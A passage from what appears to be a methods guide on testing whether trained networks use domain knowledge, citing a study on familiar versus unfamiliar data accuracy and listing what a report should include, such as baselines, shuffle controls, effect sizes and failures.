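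Scores on familiar data are a poor substitute for testing on data where the shortcut fails. Ying and colleagues measured whether networks answered correctly from the relevant objects alone and ignored changes to irrelevant ones. Across many networks, accuracy on familiar questions had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Adding these measures did not improve the prediction of accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

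### What to report

A reader can judge a claim that training improved a network's use of domain knowledge if the report gives:

- the concepts, with their definitions, the source and error rate of their labels, and which ones the training used
- the layers tested, and how the researchers chose them
- the results for the baselines, including the raw input, an untrained network and the same network trained without the knowledge
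- the controls, including how the researchers shuffled the knowledge, how many shuffles they tried, and how random directions performed in the interventions
- the size of each effect on encoding, use and task accuracy, with a 95% interval and the number of training runs behind it
- the failures, including concepts that didn't improve, interventions that had no effect, abilities that got worse, and settings that the researchers tried and dropped
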